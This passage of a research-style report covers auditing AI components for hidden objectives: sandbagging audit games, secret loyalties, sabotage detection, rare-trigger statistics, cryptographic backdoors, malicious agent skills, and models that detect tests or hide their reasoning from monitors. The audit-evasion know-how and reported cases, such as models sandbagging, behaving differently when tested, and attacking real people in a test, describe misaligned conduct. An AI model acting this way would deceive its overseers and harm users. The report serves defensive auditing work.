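The success rates also don't account for false positives, because every model in the collection has a hidden behaviour. In this respect they resemble recall. An agent that listed the same ten common faults every time would sometimes be right, and the score would not penalise it for reporting faults in a harmless model.

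Some models may also show their behaviour too weakly for an auditor to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 models from a smaller version of the collection with their clean host, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and did so at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the host's. The success rates in the table come from the larger Llama models, which may show their behaviours more strongly.

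Agents that run audits introduce another source of error, because their results depend on what they have read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to measure how often models cheat on impossible coding tasks. The audited models stayed the same, but one model's average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditing agent could read records of that model's earlier behaviour. Another score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the agent was given an example code project. An auditor who uses such an agent to compare a host with and without a component should therefore give the agent identical instructions and materials both times.

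### Auditors also accuse harmless models

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game that included harmless models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless their input contained a particular password or format. The team gave some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

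In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

| Model | Truth | Estimate, first phase | Estimate, second phase |
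|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one type of security task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they accused all three harmless models of having hidden objectives and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. The auditors' estimates may overstate their confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme estimates.

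Training helped because a single correct example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full ability. Cedar's scores rose sharply after the auditors trained it on one solved problem. But the same training raised a harmless model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors also ran out of time to try this on Oak's security task, where a later test showed that the training raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

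### What the clean host adds

Component auditors can compare the host model with and without the component, an advantage that the auditors in this game did not have. Taylor and colleagues barred the auditors from identifying the original model behind each test model, because they could then have compared the two. The only model they could use for comparison was Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model they knew to be harmless.

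A comparison with the originals would probably have classified all five models correctly. Harmless models could score at most 5 points below their originals on any task in the game, while sandbagging models had to score at least 10 points higher on some task with the password than without it. The clearest case was Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging, although it was effectively their own harmless reference model.

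A drop in performance would be weaker evidence in a real component audit. Training had lowered Baobab's and Maple's scores on the security task by about 10 points, so the team that built them left those results out of the game. An auditor who found such a drop with a real adapter couldn't easily tell whether the adapter was hiding the host's ability or had damaged it, and ordinary components damage their hosts fairly often.

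Auditors can also use the clean host to separate what a component adds from what the host already did. *AuditBench* warns that its agent may find faults that the original Llama model already had. None of the tools it tested compares the audited model with that original, although anyone auditing an adapter could make that comparison.

Kocher and colleagues made such a comparison on the public version of the 2025 model. Their list included words that matched a third of the 52 claims, and "AI" appeared near the top in several spellings. "AI" points to what the claims have in common, which the 2025 teams had to explain. The comparison didn't require the training data, which the unsuccessful team lacked, but it wasn't a blind trial.

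The clean host can also help an auditor obtain a confession. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) collected answers to ordinary questions from *AuditBench* models that had learned their hidden behaviours from documents, then trained fresh copies of the clean host to imitate those answers. The copies picked up the hidden behaviours but were worse at concealing them. When asked directly, they confessed in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the originals. The 65% is somewhat inflated because it uses the best point in each copy's training.

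In a blind test, a separate model read three answers and tried to name the hidden behaviour. It identified at least the topic 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the originals. The gain largely disappeared when the researchers trained a different, smaller Llama model instead of the clean host, and it was much smaller for models with the stronger training against confession. When the researchers trained a copy to imitate a model with no hidden behaviour, it still seemed to confess to two of the 14 behaviours in up to 16.5% of answers, so this method needs a control too.

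### Why auditors still need to know where to look

An auditor who has a similar model for comparison still doesn't know which inputs to try. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trained two similar models, one on harmless data only and the other on data that also contained a hidden harmful behaviour. The two performed almost equally well on harmless inputs, and the auditors had to say which was compromised.

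Auditors of image classifiers were right every time when they had hints and used adversarial attacks, which search for changes to an image that make the classifier give a wrong answer. Other methods had mixed results. Few of the methods for image classifiers had an equivalent for language models. Auditors of language models needed hints about the kind of input that would trigger the behaviour, and could then find the behaviour with ordinary black-box and white-box methods.

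A component's advertised job is a weak hint of this kind. The hidden objective of a shopping tool probably involves shopping. But auditors still have thousands of brands and products to check, and a component can also have an objective unrelated to its job.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much such knowledge matters. Their models secretly favoured one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. They hardly ever did so in other conversations.

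The tests included five black-box techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking the model directly, starting its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers from each model at each level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
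| Also what kind of conversation activates the loyalty | 0% |
| Also which politician it favours, but not what activates it | 17% |

The 17% rate is five answers out of 30, for one technique on one model. Many of the other rates at that level were still zero. The samples are too small to rule out a low detection rate in the first three rows, but an auditor who started with no suspicion would probably have found nothing.

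Comparing these models with their clean hosts on ordinary conversations would probably not have helped much either, because their next-word predictions were almost identical there. Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, so a method that examines the weights might have done better.

Once the auditors had a suspect, they needed the clean host for comparison. When Petri was given both the politician and the activating condition, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations, but the same model without the hidden loyalty gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. An auditor who tested only the suspect model would have treated the 40% as strong evidence of a hidden loyalty.

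Changing the politician's name was also a useful control. With fixed prompts that disclosed everything, the medium-sized model showed the loyalty in 18% of answers about the favoured politician and in 4% to 8% of answers about four others. In principle, an auditor could find the loyalty by trying many names and conditions. But testing 50 politicians under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

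A model given suitable instructions can also mislead black-box and white-box audits into confident wrong answers, as Daniels, Moodley and colleagues showed in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026).

### From whole models to components

These results apply most directly to adapters, because the *AuditBench* models, the public version of the 2025 model and the secretly loyal models are all LoRA adapters or hosts with one merged in. But none of them also does an advertised job, as a real adapter would, so a real one would probably be harder to audit. Its maker could also be more careful than the researchers who built these models. According to Prasanna and colleagues, no existing test model reliably evades an audit by planning.

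The success rates probably don't transfer to skills and tools. Auditors can read a skill's text, so they don't need to elicit a confession, and it makes no sense to have a weather service write the user's messages. But auditors still need a hint about where to look, because a tool that favours one hotel chain looks normal until somebody asks about hotels.

For skills, the closest trials to blind audits are tests of detection software. Guo and colleagues planted malicious behaviour in thousands of skills. Li, Chen and colleagues planted a preference for a sports brand in a shopping skill, and all six of their detectors missed it. Neither study shows whether a person or an agent could find the hidden objective by running the host with and without the skill.

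In the trial most relevant to subagents, a human took the subagent's place. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to carry out ten research projects honestly, then repeat them while trying to reach a false conclusion. This produced 10 honest traces and 12 sabotaged ones. The 25 auditors had 90 minutes for each trace and could use AI models and run experiments.

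Human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged traces from honest ones. Given one of each, an auditor would find the sabotaged trace more suspicious about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The auditors fully identified a given act of sabotage in only 17% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% and 32% on the same measures without running any experiments, but the study was too small to establish that it was better than the human auditors.

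These scores are much worse than the 97% in Laws and colleagues' trial, where the auditor knew that an attack had happened and the attacks were cruder. A subagent that sabotages its work by choosing a poor experiment leaves a trace that an honest but careless subagent could also have left. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of traces involved sabotage, about 98% of the auditors' accusations would be wrong.

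The auditors also saw each trace on its own. Every sabotaged project had an honest version, and reading the two together would have shown that their conclusions differed. For a subagent, the equivalent comparison would be a substitution test, which would be slow for work like this because each project could take up to two weeks.

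## How many tests does it take to catch a component that rarely misbehaves?

An auditor who doesn't know what triggers a hidden objective can only run many tests and hope that one of them sets it off. If the trigger appears in one test in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. A maker can build a trigger so rare that no realistic number of tests would find it, and the auditor then needs more access or a different defence.

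### The basic calculation

Suppose the trigger appears in a share e of tests. One test misses it with probability 1 − e, so m independent tests all miss it with probability:

(1 − e)^m

To catch the trigger with probability 1 − h, the auditor needs enough tests to bring this number down to h. When e is small, that takes about:

m ≈ ln(1/h) ÷ e

For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, the chance of missing it, h, must be 0.05, so ln(1/h) is about 3. If the trigger appears in a fraction e = 0.001 of tests, the auditor needs ln(1/h)/e, or about 3,000 tests. The trigger first appears after 1,000 tests on average, but an auditor who stopped at 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time.

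| Share of tests with the trigger | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At two minutes per run, 3,000 runs take about four days and 30,000 take about six weeks.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same calculation to public safety tests for language models. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, there is a 59% chance that all 520 answers will be harmless. If it does so for one in 100, the chance is only 0.5%. Getting 520 harmless answers is therefore strong evidence against a misbehaviour rate of one in 100, but only weak evidence against a rate of one in 1,000.

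Real audits usually need more tests than the table shows because a component may not act every time its trigger appears. If it acts 70% of the time, as the secretly loyal models did, the number of tests needed rises from 3,000 to about 4,300.

Tests are also rarely independent. Suppose the trigger is a phrase in the user's request, and the auditor runs 600 requests five times each. All five runs of a request contain the phrase or none do, so the auditor has 600 chances to find it instead of 3,000. For a trigger that appears in one request in 1,000, the chance of catching it falls from 95% to 45%. Requests written from a template have a milder form of this problem. Kaur uses a standard correction:

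Effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here n is the number of tests, k is the number written from each template, and r is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 tests per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

### What a clean record shows

The calculation also works in reverse. If n tests all come back clean, the auditor can look for the highest rate of misbehaviour that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.05 gives:

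95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean tests the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't show that the drug never causes it. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An auditor should ask similar questions about tests of a component, because a test that doesn't record network traffic can't count as a clean test for data theft.

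The risk that remains after a clean record also depends on how suspicious the component was before testing. Suppose 4% of components have a trigger that appears in 0.1% of tests, and the rest have no hidden behaviour. After 520 clean tests, the probability that a component has a trigger falls only from 4% to 2.4%. After 3,000, it falls to 0.2%.

The bound applies to a single run, but a company may use a component thousands of times. If a trigger appears in one run in 10,000, both in tests and in use, an audit of 3,000 tests will miss it 74% of the time. A company that then runs the component 10,000 times has a 63% chance of encountering it at least once.

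Repeated attempts matter even more if harm takes several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that failed all ten tests at each of four steps in a dangerous task. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A component that leaves files for its next run would be closer to the second case.

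All these bounds assume that the trigger is as common in use as in the tests. Kaur points out that, without some link between the two rates, clean tests put no limit on the rate in use. The prompts in two public safety benchmarks resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled a sample of 9,089 real user requests. Those benchmarks imitate attackers, so they are meant to differ somewhat from ordinary requests, but an auditor can't assume that a convenient set of tests resembles a customer's work. Tests are even less representative of use if the component recognises them and deliberately behaves well in them.

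### Why a control run doesn't help

A control run prevents false alarms, but it can't reveal behaviour that never occurred. If no test contains the trigger, a component with a backdoor behaves just like an honest version of itself, so comparing either one with the control gives the same result.

Control runs can reduce the chance of finding a rare trigger because they use up part of the test budget. An auditor who splits 6,000 runs evenly between runs with the component and controls has a 95% chance of catching a trigger that appears in 0.1% of tests. Running all 6,000 with the component raises this to 99.8%. For an action that is plainly wrong, such as sending a password file to a stranger, it makes sense to run the component first and add controls only for the tasks that produced something suspicious.

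This doesn't work if the hidden behaviour looks ordinary. Suppose a host already recommends a certain brand in 1% of runs, and a rare trigger raises this to 1.1%. No single recommendation is suspicious, so the auditor has to compare the two rates. The auditor would need about 163,000 runs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the sample-size formula for the shopping tool.

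### Does choosing tests cleverly help?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how badly a black-box tester can misjudge a model's average harm in use when the model may have a rare trigger. The model is either safe or has a trigger, and the two versions give identical answers unless the trigger appears. The trigger appears in a share e of tests and a share u of uses. L is the extra harm when it appears, on a scale from 0 to 1.

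For a passive tester, who draws m tests at random, the average error for at least one of the two versions must be no smaller than:

(uL ÷ 4) × (1 − e)^m

Srivastava illustrates a gap between e and u with a self-driving car that its maker seldom tested in snow, sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of tests and 20% of uses, and L is 1. The true risks of the two versions then differ by 0.2. After 100 tests, the minimum error is 0.045, because the tester has probably seen only answers that both versions would give and has to guess. After 3,000 tests, the minimum error falls to 0.0025.

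An adaptive tester can choose any input and use earlier answers to decide what to try next. To defeat this tester, Srivastava places the triggers at random, in such a way that the answers to earlier tests give no clue to where they are. Every new test has the same chance e of hitting one, however the tester chose it, and the minimum error is:

(eL ÷ 4) × (1 − me)

This bound contains e where the passive one has u. In the same example, it is about 0.0002 after 100 tests. Srivastava explains that triggers placed at random are, on average, as rare in use as in tests, so they add little risk. The result shows that clever questions don't always find a trigger faster than random ones, but not that a common danger can stay hidden from a tester who is free to try anything.

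For that stronger claim, Srivastava relies on the cryptographic assumption that some functions can't feasibly be reversed without a secret. The deployment environment has the secret and can include a trigger in every input, while the tester has practically no chance of producing one. The tester must also be unable to compute the function forward, or making a trigger would be easy. These are worst cases, and Srivastava doesn't argue that ordinary models behave this way.

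### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Cryptography can also defeat a direct comparison between a clean model and a compromised one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this using digital signatures in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

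In one example, a bank buys a model for deciding on loans. The model treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, a backdoor approves the loan. Otherwise the model makes its normal decision. The maker can sell a service that tells applicants how to change a few insignificant digits in their application so that it contains a valid signature.

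Even if the bank has the original model and can query both versions without limit, it can't feasibly find one application on which they differ. An auditor who compares a host model with and without a component would fail for the same reason. If only one 128-bit string could set off a backdoor, random testing would need about 10³⁹ attempts. Seeing examples doesn't help either, because a signature for one application is useless for another.

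This version hides the trigger, but somebody inspecting the model might find the checking procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also hid backdoors from an inspector who has the weights and training data, but only in certain simple kinds of network.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in general in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They assume that makers routinely scramble their models before release, using a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. An inspector then can't tell a scrambled model with a backdoor from one without. Their version for language models also needs a way to hide the signature in ordinary-looking text, because words have no insignificant digits to change. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. An auditor could also reject any scrambled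 adapter, since honest makers have little reason to publish one.

The signature trick is much more practical for a remote tool, because a server can check a signature with a few lines of ordinary code. The tool's operator could return honest results to everyone except users whose requests contained a valid signature, and outsiders would not see the check.

### Reconstructing a trigger from examples

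Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data, not cryptography. The attacker adds examples that teach the model when to misbehave. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't give the attacker the kind of advantage that a secret signing key does.

In the proof, the attacker installs the backdoor by labelling some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, then training the model to learn the rule that separates them. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

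Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defenders' models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples.

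The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor who has them already knows there is a backdoor. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when an auditor has logs of the misbehaviour and wants to know what else would trigger it.

In one experiment, the defender didn't know the trigger, which was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender had to collect examples from the compromised model, using an existing method for guessing triggers. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but when it had ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

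The proof also assumes that the defender has the model's weights and that the rule entered the model only through poisoned labels. It covers an adapter trained on poisoned data, but not one whose maker edited the weights directly, nor any backdoor that queries a remote service to decide whether to act. Many third-party tools are themselves remote services. Kaneko's result does not apply to them, so a clean record still supports only the 3/n bound.

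### Finding out what to test

An auditor needs far fewer tests if they can make the trigger appear more often. The component's own text is usually the best source of information about the trigger. Suppose a skill's script uploads files only on computers whose name ends in "-prod". Random tests might never trigger the upload, but an auditor who reads the script can rename the test machine and see the upload on the first run. Decoys similarly make the trigger appear more often.

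An auditor can catch the component without knowing its exact trigger. Suppose reading the source suggests 20 possible conditions and one of them is right. If the component misbehaves in 70% of runs that meet that condition, testing each condition three times takes 60 runs and has a 97% chance of catching it.

An auditor with the source code can get past even a signature check. The auditor can't forge the signature, but can edit a copy of the script to skip the check, then watch what the copy does. This fails if the script downloads the important part only after receiving a valid signature, although a script that does so is already suspicious.

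White-box access to an adapter can also provide a list of candidate trigger words. The weight-based methods described earlier sometimes ranked a trigger word first or second, and testing 100 candidates three times each takes only 300 runs. The detectors that score an adapter's weights don't need a trigger.

Srivastava gives a formula for another white-box method, a probe that detects the trigger from a model's activations. With a perfect probe, about 39,000 samples would be enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however rare the trigger is in tests. But the method needs samples from real use, and someone who had those could measure the harm directly, with the same accuracy, by running the model on about 740 of them.

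A skilled tester can also replace many random tests. Kaur describes a hypothetical testing campaign that would produce the harmful behaviour in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is bad fall by a factor of nine. For a trigger that appears in 0.1% of random tests, it would take about 2,200 clean tests to lower the odds as much. To check that the 90% is realistic, the auditor has to try the campaign on components with known hidden behaviour. A campaign counts as one test even if it includes 100 questions, because each question depends on the answers before it.

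### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first. The method needs only black-box access. It runs the model on random inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer to the user's original input. It never relies on the model's own answer to that input, which might contain the trigger.

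They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at 100, but is wrong for 15% of inputs. Suppose the user wants 7 + 5, and the program might have a backdoor for that sum.

1. Pick a random number, such as 40.
2. Ask the program for 7 + 40, which is 47.
3. Ask it for 5 − 40, which wraps around to 65.
4. Ask it for 47 + 65, which wraps around to 12, the correct answer.

The program never receives 7 + 5. If each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, the final answer is wrong at most about 39% of the time. Repeating the steps with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

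This works because addition has a known structure that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some other tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. However, their basic method for linear tasks can make a small error in the model 20n times as large, where n is the number of input features, which is a factor of 2,000 for 100 features.

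Nobody has a formula that connects the right discharge letter for one patient to the letters for random other patients, so the method doesn't yet apply to most of what language models do. As a rough substitute, a trusted model could paraphrase each request before the component receives it. That would probably remove a signature hidden in the exact wording, but a trigger that depends on the subject of the request would still work.

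Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a maker can rebuild any neural network so that its answers stay the same but standard training methods no longer change its weights. They also considered adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the input change that triggers it, but a maker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

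## What can be done about a component that behaves differently when tested?

An auditor who runs enough tests will eventually meet a rare trigger, provided it can occur in a test at all. Some components can pass any number of tests and still misbehave in use, for one of three reasons:

- The component changes after the auditor has approved it.
- The component looks for signs of a test environment and behaves well when it finds them.
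- The component is a remote service, and its server chooses what to return to each caller.

Changes after approval have caused most of the known cases and are the easiest to prevent. For the other two causes, auditors can learn from people who study malware and car emissions. The host model makes testing harder still, because recent models often infer that they may be in a test.

### Components that changed after approval

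In June 2026 the security company AIR described an experiment with a harmless skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill directed the agent to follow setup instructions on a site that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. The link at first led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. After people installed it, AIR changed the page to instruct agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which says it reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and AIR was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time.

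Hoppe (2026) concluded in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that an honest author could have written all of the skill's instructions. Only the address was wrong, so reviewers had little to object to in the text.

The email tool postmark-mcp took its name from Postmark, an email company that had nothing to do with it. According to Postmark's September 2025 statement, the tool's author built trust over 15 versions, then released one that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. Koi Security, the company that reported the tool, traced the copying to a single added line of code.

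Zenity Labs, another security company, found the same approach on the skill registry skills.sh. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills under similar names, waited for the download counts to grow, and then added instructions to collect passwords and keys. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, although one user can account for many installs. The registry has removed the skills that Zenity identified, but copies remain on users' machines until somebody deletes them.

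The usual protection against such changes is pinning, which means telling the agent to install only one reviewed version. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four popular coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin (a package that can contain skills and tools) but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's source could supply different code, and the agent would still report the pinned version. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so they could install the different code without any action by the user. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed their agents. Google retired the affected program instead, and Microsoft had not released a fix when AIR published its findings.

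| Case | What changed | Would correct pinning have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| AIR's skill | A web page outside the skill | No, because the skill stayed the same |
| postmark-mcp | The tool, in a new version | Yes, for users who stayed on an earlier version |
| Cloned skills on skills.sh | The skills' instructions | Yes, for users who had pinned a harmless version |
| Plugin4Shell | The code that arrived in place of the pinned version | Yes, this was a failure to check the pin |

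### Pinning and auditing every version

To check a pin properly, the agent computes a hash of the files it received and compares it with the hash of the files the auditor approved. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character in the file changes the hash. The agent should run this check each time it loads the component, because a file can also change after installation.

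The hash has to cover everything the host will read. For AIR's skill, an auditor could have saved a copy of the setup page with the skill and blocked the agent from visiting the live one. That doesn't work for a remote tool because its code stays on the operator's server, so a user can pin the tool's description but not its answers.

Pinning also keeps old mistakes in place. A user who never updates misses security fixes. A matching hash shows only that the component is the one the auditor approved, so if the auditor overlooked a hidden objective, the pinned component still has it.

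Users who want updates need an audit of each new version. An audit of 3,000 runs takes about four days, so auditing all 16 versions of postmark-mcp would have taken about 67 days. Comparing each version with the one before is much faster. The auditor can read the changed lines first, then use the previous version as the "without" arm. For postmark-mcp, sending a single test email with both versions would have shown the extra recipient, as long as the auditor recorded what left the machine.

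A patient maker could spread a change over many versions, making each step too small to attract attention. The auditor should therefore also compare the new version with the last one that had a full audit. This comparison can still miss a hidden objective that was there from the start, because both versions would contain it.

### What road tests revealed about Volkswagen

US regulators used to test cars' emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on the rollers, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

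The US Environmental Protection Agency later explained that Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The researchers hadn't needed to know any of this, because they compared the same car in two environments and the software detected only one of them as a test.

Their third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road. This useful control showed that road driving doesn't by itself make a diesel car exceed the limit many times over. But the difference didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation.

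### Comparing a component in several environments

Malware analysts have the same problem, since some malicious programs look for signs of an analysis system and, if they find any, stop or do something harmless. In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware*, Balzarotti and colleagues (2010) compared each program's behaviour on an ordinary computer and on their analysis system. A simple comparison would produce many false alarms, because two computers differ in their files, clocks and network replies. The researchers therefore recorded the operating system's responses to the program on the ordinary computer and gave the program the same responses during analysis. If the program still behaved differently, it had probably detected the analysis system.

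An auditor could use this method on a script inside a skill. It works less well on the whole agent, because the host model can choose different actions even when it receives the same information. For the whole agent, the auditor has to compare rates over many runs, using SkillSentry's difference of differences with a realistic environment and an obvious test as the two conditions.

Suppose the shopping tool can detect an obvious test. The table shows how often the host might recommend the favoured brand:

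| | With the tool | Without the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic environment | 27% | 15% | 12 points |
| Obvious test | 16% | 15% | 1 point |

The difference of differences is 11 points. An auditor would need about 380 runs in each of the four arms for an 80% chance of detecting it. A result like this is more suspicious than the 12-point difference alone, because better product data could explain why a tool favours a brand, but would much less easily explain why the preference nearly disappears in a test.

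The comparison fails if the component detects that both environments are tests, because it then behaves well in every arm. Using several environments built by different people helps avoid shared telltale signs. SkillSentry's decoys could be one such sign if every test used the same kind of fake password file.

A remote server can identify who is calling, so it doesn't need to examine the test environment. It could give honest answers to an auditor's account and different ones to paying customers. To check for this, the auditor can send the same request at the same time from an audit account and several ordinary customers' accounts. Legitimate services also give customers different prices and results, so the auditor has to measure how much responses vary among the ordinary accounts. If the operator targets only one company, other customers' accounts won't reveal it.

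### The host may suspect a test

Even if the component can't detect a test, the host model might. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report.

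Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considers it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

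It might seem that this can't distort a with-and-without comparison, since the host is equally suspicious in both arms. That is true only if suspicion changes both arms by the same amount. Suppose a skill contains a hidden instruction to upload a private file, and the host never uploads the file without the skill. With the skill, it does so in 30% of runs when it thinks the work is real, but in only 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the auditor will measure:

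0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

The skill's effect is 30 points in use but only about 3 in the audit. Detecting it therefore takes about 240 runs in each arm instead of about 18, and an auditor who does detect it will estimate it at a tenth of its real size.

A strange instruction in a skill may also make the host suspect a test. The host would then be more careful with the skill than without it, and the skill could appear to make the host safer.

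An auditor can't correct for this by assuming that hosts behave better in tests. The evidence on the direction is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task on which they could cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the change was only from 57% to 53%. The author describes these results as very tentative.
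- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six of the models they studied did worse in tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description had the opposite effect to a true one.
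- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were simulated.

A host that treats a test scenario as fictional may follow a malicious skill more readily than it would in real use. The test would then exaggerate the skill's effect on users but make its hidden objective easier to find.

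Researchers can measure the problem by adding a sentence about testing to half the runs in each arm, as peralice did, and checking whether the component's effect changes. But if the host already treats nearly every run as a possible test, the sentence may add little. An unchanged effect would then show only that telling the host about testing makes no further difference.

Dropping the runs in which the host mentions a test creates the same bias as dropping those in which it ignored the component. The host may also suspect a test in the remaining runs. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents write noticeably less of their reasoning when they know a monitor is present. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this can presumably also suspect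 a test without writing it down.

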